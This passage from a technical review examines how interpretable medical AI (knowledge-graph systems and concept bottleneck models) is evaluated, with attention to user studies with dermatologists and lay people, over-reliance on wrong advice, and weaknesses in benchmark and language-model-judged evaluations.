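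When an error in the graph is corrected, a system that looks up facts for each patient can use the correction in the next case. A system whose weights were trained on the graph keeps the old fact until developers retrain it. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on biomedical questions. Looking up UMLS facts gave 6% to 12% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than training models on UMLS. But it was only about 0.4% better than BioBERT, a medical language model with no UMLS training, so the main advantage of lookup here may be that it is easier to update.

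Graph neural networks fall in between. Developers can replace an edge without retraining, but the network learned its weights on the old graph, so it may not use the new edge correctly.

### Defences

Recording where each fact came from helps most against linking errors. In MM-KG, each finding has a pointer to its source record and the time of the observation, and a separate edge links the finding to a medical concept. A doctor who doubts "psoriasis" could follow the pointer back to "no family history of psoriasis". A developer could then delete that link without changing the rest of the graph. If MM-KG finds no valid concept for a finding, it leaves the finding unlinked, which is much safer than linking it to a wrong concept such as serine.

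A model can also use the source of an edge. GraphMed-LT keeps facts observed in the patient separate from retrieved background facts. The paper gives this separation as one reason that irrelevant retrieved facts have little effect. A display could make the same distinction, so that doctors know which steps to check against the patient and which against a textbook.

The evidence for confidence scores is weaker. MedCo gives the model a confidence score for each edge, along with the language model's written rationale and statistics from the hospital records. On one dataset, the edges and the graph network raised its main accuracy measure from 45.1 to 48.6, and adding the scores, rationales and statistics raised it only to 48.7. Scores may be more useful for filtering out doubtful edges, but only if edges with lower scores are wrong more often. In *MedKGent* (2025), a graph of almost three million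 edges that language models extracted from research abstracts, most edges have high scores, with 0.95 especially common. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but overconfident models would also give mostly high scores.

A system can also abstain. MedCo's language model may answer "cannot decide" instead of inventing a relation. *Import What You Need* (2026) applies the idea to individual hospital visits. Its model learns when to leave out the external graph, and did so for 31% of visits in one dataset. The paper compares this model with a version that leaves out the graph equally often but for randomly chosen visits. This separates any benefit of choosing the right visits from the benefit of simply using the graph less.

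Tests with altered graphs should be routine for any system that displays graph paths, because they are the only way here to detect that a model ignores its graph. Developers should test the trained model with edges deleted and shuffled, to see whether it uses the graph. They should also retrain it with an empty graph, and again with the same number of edges placed at random, to see whether the medical content improves accuracy. Both tests take little effort compared with building the graph.

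The system could also run the deletion check on each patient's path and display the result. If deleting the edge from "ring-shaped border" to "ringworm" leaves ringworm at 80%, the doctor should see that before she treats the edge as a reason for the diagnosis.

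## How clinical interpretability is measured

A deletion test can show that a model relied on the edge from "ring-shaped border" to "ringworm". Showing that doctors make better decisions when they see this edge requires a test with doctors, which few developers run.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three levels. One of them, *functionally grounded* evaluation, involves no people. Researchers instead compute a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of findings in an explanation.

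*Human-grounded* evaluation gives people, often without medical training, a simplified task. They might predict the model's diagnosis from a patient's findings and the explanation, or say which finding would have to change for the model to diagnose eczema instead of ringworm. Both tasks test whether people understand the model, even when its diagnosis is wrong.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task or something close to it. Dermatologists might diagnose patients with and without the explanations while researchers count how many of the system's errors the dermatologists catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation by another expert would help.

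Experiments with experts are slow and expensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accept tests without people when a method is too new, when an experiment on people may be unethical, or when earlier experiments have already shown that people can use this type of model. Developers of concept models often proceed as if such earlier experiments existed, but few do. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that user studies "remain scarce". The existing studies often test whether the concepts' names make sense to people, not whether the concepts help people make better decisions.

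### How many studies involve people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, of which 128 (0.7%) tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases like "user evaluation" only in titles and abstracts, and many papers mention a small user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which only about one in five had tested with users.

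They found that some researchers skipped the test on the grounds that their model was explainable by design. Developers make the same claim for concept bottlenecks. No published study has tested ReCAP, DCG-Net, GRAPE or DermKG-Net with doctors.

Graph-based systems have a similar record. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 health care systems that retrieve facts for a language model. Researchers had tested 140 of them only offline, away from clinical work. People rated the output in 94 of the studies, but rating an answer is a different task from treating a patient with its help. The retrieved paths and other intermediate steps are supposed to serve as the explanation, but only 11 of the 27 systems that used a graph had any reported evaluation of them. Only six had a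 reported evaluation of how the graph was built.

*Application of knowledge graphs in health management for chronic disease patients* reviews 15 further systems. Twelve were prototypes, three had reached the pilot stage, and none was in clinical use. Seven of the papers reported no evaluation measures.

### Concept accuracy and simulated corrections

The simplest measure for a concept model is concept accuracy, the share of findings that the encoder gets right. Low accuracy is a warning that the doctor will see findings the patient does not have, but high accuracy is less informative. Burrows are so rare in the SkinCon photographs that an encoder can be 99.8% accurate on that concept without ever detecting one, which makes it useless for scabies. A concept score can also be correct about the finding while leaking other information about the diagnosis.

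Researchers often simulate interventions, as Koh and colleagues did with knee X-rays. A program replaces the model's predicted concepts with the recorded values, so the result measures how much a doctor's corrections could help if she never made a mistake.

Some papers report "human intervention" tests in which no human takes part. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a classifier identifies an image from a written caption. For images from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong, a program added a typical concept of the correct class to each caption, and accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points. The program needed the right answer to choose that concept. This is like entering "ring-shaped border" for a patient because he has ringworm, without checking whether his patch has one.

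Two other papers make the simulation more informative. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthens the concepts recorded as present in each image, then repeats the test with the concept labels shuffled. If shuffled labels helped just as much, the improvement could not come from what the concepts mean. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) inserts wrong values as well as right ones. A model that computes its answer from the concepts should become more accurate with the right values and less accurate with the wrong ones, while a model that gets its information elsewhere should respond less to both. The paper does not treat this as a direct measure of leakage. Responsiveness also has a drawback in clinical use, because a doctor's mistakes affect the diagnosis as much as her corrections do.

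### What synthetic benchmarks add

Real datasets make it hard to tell why a correction fails, because the recorded concepts may be wrong or incomplete. These datasets also seldom resemble clinical practice. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept models. Bird photographs, where correcting a concept such as wing colour has no obvious practical purpose, appeared in 72 of the papers, and SkinCon appeared in 15.

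Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. The robots differ in features such as the shape of their head, hands and feet, and the researchers set the rule that links these features to whether a robot is a Glorp or a Drent. The researchers know every true concept and can change one thing at a time, for example by hiding a concept from the model or making the person who corrects it less reliable.

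The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck that has all the concepts in the rule. A black-box network scored 88% on the same task.

| Who corrects the concepts | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect corrector | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

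With perfect corrections, the concept model beats the black box by about four points. With an expert who is right 80% of the time, it barely matches the black box, and it does best when the expert checks only one concept. More checking probably hurts because the encoder is already right more than 80% of the time about most body parts, so the expert's corrections are less accurate on average than the predictions they replace. A doctor might likewise help more by checking the one doubtful finding than by reviewing the whole list.

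The language model was about as accurate as the simulated expert overall, but its corrections were much less useful. Across this list of concepts and a less complete one, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model 11%. The language model made most of its errors on whether a robot has knees, the concept that the encoder cannot recognise and that most needs correcting. The simulated expert's errors were spread evenly over the concepts. Real doctors' errors may be more like the language model's, since a blurred photograph that hides the scale from the encoder will often hide it from them too.

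The benchmark can also show when no correction will help. In one version, the concept list covered only six of the ten types of foot. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model's accuracy was 85.7%, still below that of the black-box model. In another version, CLIP rather than people had labelled the concepts for training, and correcting them all lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's concept scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount although no answer had changed, so the model must have been using leaked information in the exact scores. The same drop appeared on two real datasets.

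These results show how a concept model can fail, but provide little evidence of how often medical systems fail in these ways. Skirzyński and colleagues warn that accuracy on the robots may overestimate performance on real data. Synthetic benchmarks also don't test the models with people.

### Agreement with physicians' reasoning

Another approach is to write down how physicians reason about a case and measure how closely a model's explanation matches. *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did this for 511 hospital notes covering 25 disease categories. Nine physicians marked each observation in a note that supported the diagnosis, explained why, and linked it to a step in a graph based on clinical guidelines. Three senior experts checked the annotations.

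If O is the set of observations the physicians marked and Ô the set the model listed, the main scores are

observation score = |O ∩ Ô| / |O ∪ Ô|

explanation score = m / |O ∪ Ô|,

where m is the number of shared observations for which the model also gave a matching reason and linked it to the same step. Suppose the physicians marked eight observations and the model listed ten, with five in common. There are 13 different observations in total, so the observation score is 5/13, or 0.38. If the reasons and steps match for three of the five, the explanation score is 3/13, or 0.23.

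The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model overall in these tests, with different amounts of help.

| Information given to the model | Correct diagnosis | Observation score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 63.6% | 0.378 | 0.074 |
| Graph of diagnostic steps | 61.0% | 0.391 | 0.210 |
| Steps plus the evidence for each | 61.1% | 0.371 | 0.273 |

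The model is old, so its absolute scores don't show how well current systems perform, but the pattern is still informative. The full graph almost quadrupled the explanation score without improving the diagnoses. The prompts also differed between the list and the graphs, so that comparison is rough. Even so, a developer who reported only the explanation score could present the graph as a large improvement in reasoning, although it made a correct diagnosis no more likely.

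Part of the increase was almost guaranteed because the physicians had used the same graph to write their annotations, so a model given the graph could copy their steps and wording. A model that reached the right diagnosis through different but sound reasoning would score poorly.

DiReCT's "faithfulness" score compares the model's explanation with the physicians' reasoning, not with what the model computed, so in the terms used here it measures plausibility. A low score can still reveal a mistake. For one patient with bleeding in the brain, GPT-4 gave too much weight to a temporary loss of vision and too little to the blood clot on the scan, and diagnosed the wrong kind of stroke. A doctor who read that explanation would have a good chance of catching the error.

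The notes are also more complete than real ones. In 73 cases the record did not contain enough evidence for the final diagnosis, so the annotators added plausible observations. With the full graph, GPT-4 Turbo diagnosed 59% of these patients correctly from the amended notes but only 26% from the originals. Doctors most need help with records like the originals, where the decisive test may be missing.

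A small language model, Llama 3 8B, classified which observations and reasons matched. On 100 notes, it agreed with the majority of three physicians on about 89% of observations and 84% of reasons. That is accurate enough to distinguish systems whose scores are far apart, but not systems with similar scores.

### Expert ratings and questionnaires

Asking doctors what they think of an explanation is easier than observing what they do with it. In the System Causability Scale, a standard questionnaire, users rate ten statements, such as "I understood the explanations within the context of my work", on a five-point scale. Their answers can show that an explanation is confusing or takes too long to read, and a system that doctors cannot follow will probably not help them. But a doctor can understand an explanation perfectly and still accept a wrong diagnosis because of it.

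*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations in clinical decision support. Surveys were the main method in 16 of them. Attitudes were mostly positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. A measure that never gives a negative result is not much use for telling good explanations from bad ones, though the results might mean that clinicians like explanations. The studies were also small, with a median of about 16 participants.

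The questions can be too easy. Suh and colleagues found papers that simply asked people whether they thought a system was explainable. Others asked people to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Many papers did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers.

Ratings are more useful to developers if the experts also rate explanations for wrong diagnoses, without knowing which ones are wrong. For example, the two doctors who evaluated ProtoPatient found the highlighted words mostly relevant even for most of its apparent false alarms, which an average over all diagnoses would have hidden. Researchers should also report how much the raters agree. In the review of retrieval systems, only 26 of the 94 studies with human raters did so.

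### A language model in place of users

A recent study shows that a large effect on "trust" can mean little. *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for traditional Chinese medicine that asks about symptoms and displays a graph linking them to "syndromes", the patterns of symptoms that practitioners diagnose. The paper reports that the graph significantly improved trust, with an effect size of 1.82, where anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

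One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the patient in 30 cases. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each consultation with and without the graph and, from the patient's point of view, scored both versions from 1 to 5 for transparency, traceable evidence, confidence in the reasoning, completeness and trust. No patient or practitioner took part. The average score was 2.22 without the graph and 2.97 with it, just below the scale's midpoint of 3.

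The effect size is large mainly because the scores varied so little. For paired scores it is

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences.

A difference of 0.75 and an effect size of 1.82 imply a standard deviation of only about 0.41. With a standard deviation of one point, the same difference would give an effect size of 0.75. On the question about trust itself, the scores without the graph averaged 2.10, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Thirty patients would be unlikely to agree that closely, since those figures are what 27 scores of 2 and three scores of 3 would give.

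Several of the questions also favour the graph almost by definition. A consultation that displays links between symptoms and syndromes contains more traceable evidence than one that does not, and a language model can detect this from the text. The score therefore shows that the system displays what its developers built it to display, but not how a worried patient would react to the graph or whether a practitioner would read it.

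Higher trust would not necessarily be good, even if real users had given the same scores. The system's first choice was correct for 47% of over 2,000 patient records. If it did about as well on the 30 cases, about 16 of the diagnoses were wrong, and the graph may have made those more convincing too. Wang and colleagues do not report trust separately for correct and wrong diagnoses.

The study used a judge from a different company than the other models, to reduce the chance that it would favour their output, and varied the order of the two versions between cases as a further precaution. The paper acknowledges that the judge may be biased and that a controlled study with practitioners is still necessary. Of the 157 retrieval studies, 41 used language models as judges, and only 15 of those 41 reported any measure against bias.

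A language model can reasonably check whether a cited passage supports a sentence, especially if people verify a sample, as the physicians did for DiReCT. It is a poor substitute for a human user because the important question is which errors people miss. The robot benchmark shows that this substitution can fail badly, since the language model and the simulated expert had similar accuracy but very different effects on the final decision.

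### Separating right advice from wrong advice

A study with real users can also mislead if it reports only their overall accuracy. Suppose a system is right about 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, doctors make the correct decision for 88% of the patients the system gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. With explanations, the figures are 92% and 35%. Overall accuracy barely changes, from 80.4% to 80.6%, even though doctors do much worse on the patients the system gets wrong.

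| | Correct decisions when the system is right (80 patients) | Correct decisions when the system is wrong (20 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70.4 | 10.0 | 80.4 |
| With explanations | 73.6 | 7.0 | 80.6 |

The explanations made the doctors follow the system more often, whether or not it was right, so they now correct 7 of its 20 errors instead of 10. Overall accuracy is almost unchanged, which might lead the researchers to conclude wrongly that the explanations are harmless.

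If p is the system's accuracy, a the doctors' accuracy when it is right and b their accuracy when it is wrong, then

overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With p = 0.8, a one-point gain in a offsets a four-point loss in b. A rise in over-reliance is therefore harder to detect when the system is more accurate. If the system were right 90% of the time, the same doctors would score 84.2% without explanations and 86.3% with them, and the explanations would look helpful.

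Explanations that seemed harmless in the original study could lower doctors' accuracy in a new hospital where the system does worse. If the system is right about only 60% of the patients there, the doctors would be right about 72.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is 3.6 fewer correct decisions per 100 patients. Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than sending a harmless mole for a biopsy.

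*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used a design that can detect this. Each participant classified ten items, chosen so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. In one of the two experiments, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. Those who saw only the model's answer were 81% accurate, and those who also saw its concepts were 83% accurate. On the emails the model got wrong, accuracy was 55% without the concepts and 68% with them. These figures imply that both groups scored about 87% when the model was right, so nearly all of the small overall difference came from catching errors. The overall figure hid this benefit, although the evidence for it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

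Detecting such differences requires many answers on cases where the system is wrong. Suppose 16 clinicians, the typical number in the survey of clinical studies, each judge ten cases with explanations, and the system is wrong about two of them. That gives only 32 answers on the system's errors. If the clinicians get half of these right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 17 points, which is more than the 15-point loss in the example. A study of this size could easily miss serious over-reliance. Researchers can recruit more clinicians or include more cases where the system is wrong, but if errors become too common, participants may learn to distrust the system more than they would in practice.

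Diagnosis has more than two possible answers, so a doctor who rightly rejects the system's diagnosis of ringworm may still choose psoriasis when the patient has eczema. Researchers need to record both whether she overruled the system and whether her final diagnosis was correct. They also need to find out what she would have decided alone, either by asking for her diagnosis before she sees the system's or by including a group of doctors who work without it. Otherwise they cannot tell whether she followed good advice or already knew the answer.

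### What US regulators ask

In the United States, explanations can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. FDA guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in testing.

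A readable list of findings or a path through a graph could help a system meet this condition, but many of the systems described here would still fail another, which excludes software that analyses medical images. A concept model that reads skin photographs or X-rays cannot qualify, however clear its explanations are, but a graph-based system that reads only written notes might.

The condition concerns whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, not whether they catch its errors. The doctors who corrected only 7 of the system's 20 errors may have had all the information they needed to review every one.

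## Tests of concept explanations with dermatologists and lay users

A doctor can check the findings in a concept explanation against the patient and, with a concept bottleneck model, correct them. The larger studies with clinicians cover only checking, and most of the evidence on corrections comes from lay people.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 dermatology clinicians to decide whether each of ten photographs showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, with help from a concept bottleneck model that used 22 of the SkinCon findings. The clinicians saw a score for each finding and could change it with a slider, which updated the diagnosis. Half of them also saw heat maps. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs, well below its usual 88%.

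Nobody in this study worked without the model, saw only its diagnosis, or saw the concepts without sliders, so the study can show how clinicians used the sliders but not whether they did better with the model than alone. Bogani and colleagues point out these gaps and include the missing groups in their own experiments, but with lay people. They divided 705 participants among four versions of a task: no AI, the model's answer alone, the answer with six concepts, and the answer with six concepts that users could switch on or off. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest".

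Two larger studies tested concept explanations with clinicians. Such explanations are fairly uncommon in this field. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI tools for skin cancer, eight of which used text explanations based on concepts dermatologists know.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) showed 116 clinicians images of melanomas and ordinary moles. The clinicians made their diagnoses alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation listed the characteristics the AI had detected, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlined where they were. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and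 colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images with an AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, the dermatologists diagnosed the same images with both the AI's diagnosis and explanations.

The table gives users' accuracy with each kind of support. The figures for "melanoma or mole" are balanced accuracy.

| Task and users | No AI | AI's answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts users could change |
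|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, 363 lay people | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows, 342 lay people | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Melanoma or mole, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | not tested |
| Melanoma or mole, 76 dermatologists | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | not tested |
| Melanoma or keratosis, 12 clinicians | not tested | not tested | not tested | 78.3% |

### Whether concepts improve accuracy

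Most of the improvement over working alone came from the AI's answer. Adding concepts raised accuracy by another one to three points, but only the 2.8-point gain among the 76 dermatologists was statistically significant (p = 0.013).

That gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The order of the sessions could also explain the gain, because every dermatologist saw the images with the plain diagnosis first and with explanations second. Chanda and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors have a poor memory for individual medical images, but the dermatologists could still have benefited from practice or from a second look. A control group given the plain diagnosis in both sessions would have shown how large that benefit was.

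The 116 clinicians in the 2024 study gained only 0.9 points from explanations (p = 0.34). Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The later AI was more accurate (86.5% balanced accuracy against 81%). Participants in the later study only had to make a diagnosis, while those in the earlier one also rated their confidence and trust. The later display showed only the AI's most confident explanation, while the earlier one listed every characteristic the AI had detected, including doubtful ones. This last reason would fit ReCAP's results, since it made fewer errors in its explanations partly by listing fewer findings. Nobody has tested the reasons separately.

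The two studies had different results on who benefits from explanations. In the 2024 study, the clinicians most involved in dermoscopy (examining skin with a dermatoscope) gained the most, while those who rarely practised it became less accurate. In the 2025 study, years of experience made no difference.

Concepts helped lay people more in a card game. Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a concept model that read the cards. With an accurate model, players chose the best move 91% of the time if they saw its concepts and 85% if they saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. The concepts were facts such as the total value of the player's cards, which a player can check at a glance. Each group had only 13 players, and the overall benefit of concepts was only just significant in a one-sided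 test (p = 0.042).

### Whether people caught more of the AI's errors

When the email model was wrong, seeing the concepts raised people's accuracy to 68%, about the same as for people who had no AI. The model's answer alone had probably misled some people, and the concepts seem to have undone that harm.

The sparrow experiment went differently. Bogani and colleagues report accuracy for the eight images the model got right, and most of the figures for the two it got wrong can be calculated from the totals. Rounding could shift the calculated figures by four or five points.

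| Support | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Concepts users could change | 89% | 60% |

People who saw the concepts accepted more of the model's correct answers, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. When the model was wrong, they also did worse than people without AI, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Most people have some idea of what a fraudulent email looks like and can check the model's list of concepts against that. Someone who has never heard of a Le Conte's sparrow has less knowledge to check the list against and may take it as confirmation of the model's answer.

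The 116 clinicians did not catch more errors with explanations either. They agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 63% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis and 68% when they also saw the explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −1 to 11 points, so explanations may have made no difference or may have increased over-reliance considerably.

Among the 76 dermatologists, the gain in accuracy probably came mostly from accepting correct advice. For the diagnoses with eye-tracking data, their agreement with the AI rose from 85.5% to 87.4% with explanations. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting more wrong advice lowers agreement, so accuracy and agreement can both rise only if people gain more from following correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice. This is an estimate because the eye-tracking data cover only about 60% of the diagnoses.

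Furby and colleagues report that clinicians who made no interventions agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time, which they interpret as too much trust. Their percentages fit a split by diagnosis rather than by clinician, with 88 diagnoses in which the clinician left the sliders alone and 32 in which they moved at least one. In those 32, the clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time.

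Clinicians may have used the sliders mainly when they already doubted the model. If so, the model was probably right more than 70% of the time when they left the sliders alone, and 82% agreement is less excessive than it looks. Overall, the clinicians' accuracy and agreement imply that they were right about 90% of the time when the model was right and about half the time when it was wrong. Without an unaided group, it is unclear whether they made those errors because they followed the model or would have made them anyway.

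### What happened when people corrected the concepts

Seven of the 12 clinicians moved sliders, making 93 changes in total, and two of them made almost 60 of those changes. Furby and colleagues classified 48 changes as corrections, in which a clinician changed a score once, to nearly 0 or 1. They classified the other 45 as adjustments, in which a clinician chose an in-between value or changed the same score repeatedly, often to see how the model would respond. The clinicians with heat maps made only 11 changes, none of them corrections.

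The changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but they did not improve the model's diagnosis, which tended to get worse as clinicians changed more concepts. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. The large gains that Koh and colleagues simulated on knee X-rays did not appear here.

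Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the clinicians weigh findings differently. The list of findings may also be part of the problem, since different diseases often share the same SkinCon findings. A simple check would be to give the model all 22 correct findings and measure how often its diagnosis is right, but they do not report doing this.

Bogani and colleagues tested how accurate their models were when given the correct concepts. With all six concepts correct, the sparrow model identified every test image correctly, compared with 81% when it used its own concept predictions. The email model improved only from 92% to 93%. This may explain much of the difference between their two experiments, since correcting concepts could fix the sparrow model's wrong answers but few of the email model's.

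The users' results fit this. Users answered correctly for 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues put more weight on how easy the concepts are to judge, since a striped chest is easier to recognise than an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows and 74% for emails.

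Participants changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, they changed 22% and 9%. But they left at least two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged, partly because about a third of the people who could change concepts never did (30 of 86 with sparrows and 31 of 87 with emails).

When Bogani and colleagues left out these inactive people, accuracy on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% among people who saw only the model's answer. Accuracy on cases the model got wrong rose from 60% to 65%. But the comparison is no longer fair, because people who click on features are probably more careful in general, and the answer-only group still includes its less careful members.

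Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection problem but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because excluding inactive people did not help much in the email experiment. That argument is not very strong, since being careful may matter more when the answer is visible in a picture. The fair comparison, which includes everyone, is 83% against 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

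The sparrow experiment had another selection problem. Bogani and colleagues excluded 130 people from the group without AI for failing attention checks, but only nine from the group that could change concepts. The people who remained in the group without AI were probably unusually attentive, so the experiment may understate how much the AI helped.

In the card game, too, corrections seemed to help only with the less accurate model. Among players who had that model and no heat maps, those who used the sliders chose the best move 84% of the time, compared with 76% for those who did not. With the more accurate model, the figures were 84% for slider users and 87% for the others. These players also chose whether to use the sliders, and the groups were tiny.

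### Melanoma explanations that clinicians could not change

In both melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians could read the AI's findings but not correct them. The 2024 system is otherwise close to a concept bottleneck. A network detects characteristics of melanomas and moles, and a fixed rule gives a diagnosis of melanoma if the network finds at least two melanoma characteristics. This rule is easier to follow than learned weights. If the display lists exactly two melanoma characteristics and the clinician is sure that one is absent, she can work out that the diagnosis should change to mole.

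The characteristics are not independent evidence for the diagnosis, though. The 14 dermatologists who labelled the images already knew each diagnosis and chose characteristics to explain it. One of them labelled most of the moles "melanoma simulator", a term for a mole that resembles a melanoma. The AI learned to give this as its most common reason for diagnosing a mole. Chanda and colleagues report that many participants disagreed with this reason. It is also a poor explanation because it names no particular feature a clinician could look for.

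The 2025 system predicts the diagnosis and the characteristics separately from one shared network, so it is not a true bottleneck. This allowed Chanda and colleagues to also train it on images that had a diagnosis but no labelled characteristics, to make it more accurate on new images. But the diagnosis no longer depends on the displayed characteristics, so it would stay the same even if dermatologists could correct one, as in DCG-Net. The 2.8-point gain is therefore evidence for showing characteristics next to a diagnosis, but not for computing the diagnosis from them.

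### Confidence, trust and attention

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised the 116 clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%, compared with seeing only the AI's diagnosis. But on a ten-point scale, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, increases of only 3% to 4%. The larger percentages are probably averages of the relative change for each image, which exaggerate increases because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as −50%.

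The clinicians became slightly more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy did not clearly improve, so even this small rise in confidence is a concern.

Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with them. It averaged 7.6 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed, which matches what Schwartz and colleagues heard in their interviews with hospital staff. For melanomas, trust was also slightly higher when the AI listed the same characteristics that the clinician had chosen when working alone. Telling clinicians how certain the AI was made no difference, since trust averaged 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

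In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, lay people did not trust the model more when they saw its concepts. Those who changed the concepts were less likely than people who saw only its answer to say that the model could outperform a human novice. They may have lost some trust because they noticed its mistakes.

Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct answer, like the doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis of melanoma because she sees no veil. Bogani and colleagues looked for this in the sparrow images the model had classified correctly. Each wrong concept lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 28% among people who could only read the concepts, but the odds did not fall among people who could change them. Being able to fix a wrong finding may therefore help people keep a correct diagnosis. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the groups was just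 significant (p = 0.042), neither trend was significant by itself, and no image had more than two wrong concepts.

The questionnaires in the study by Furby and colleagues provide little evidence about whether the explanations worked. The 12 clinicians rated the explanations an average of 0.68 out of 1 on the System Causability Scale, which is a typical score. In the card game, players who had the accurate model but saw no concepts gave a rating of 0.74, as high as the ratings from some groups that could see and change concepts.

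Eye tracking does not rely on what people report. Chanda and colleagues counted fixations, brief pauses of the eye on one point. With only the AI's diagnosis, the dermatologists averaged 14 fixations on images where they agreed with the AI and 20 where they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 17 and 23. They evidently looked harder when they disagreed with the AI. The extra fixations with explanations could mean that they checked the findings against the image, or just that they had more to read on the screen. As Chanda and colleagues note, eye tracking cannot show why someone looked at something.

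### When concepts helped

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when users find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively change them. The sparrow experiment met the first two conditions, and about two-thirds of the people who could change concepts did so. Their check with correct concepts suggests a fourth condition, that correcting the concepts must also correct the model's answer. Developers can test this before recruiting users. The evidence for all four conditions comes mainly from lay people.

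In melanoma diagnosis, concepts may not be easy to identify, even for clinicians. Chanda and colleagues compared the characteristics that pairs of clinicians chose for the same image and found an average overlap of only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's overlap with the clinicians was about the same (0.27). Some pairs of clinicians had made different diagnoses, which lowers the overlap. Still, if two clinicians often describe the same lesion differently, one may consider the other's correction an error.

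Clinicians' accuracy improved significantly only in the 2025 melanoma study, in which they could not change the findings. Showing only the most confident explanation may have helped, but that is a guess. The 12 clinicians who could correct a concept bottleneck did not measurably benefit from doing so, although a moderate benefit could easily go undetected in a study of ten photographs.

None of these studies tested a differential diagnosis, since each diagnostic task had only two possible answers. With 20 possible diseases, a clinician would probably have many more concepts to check. Bogani and colleagues expect that users would be less confident in such tasks and might therefore benefit more from concepts, but that the longer list could also overwhelm them.

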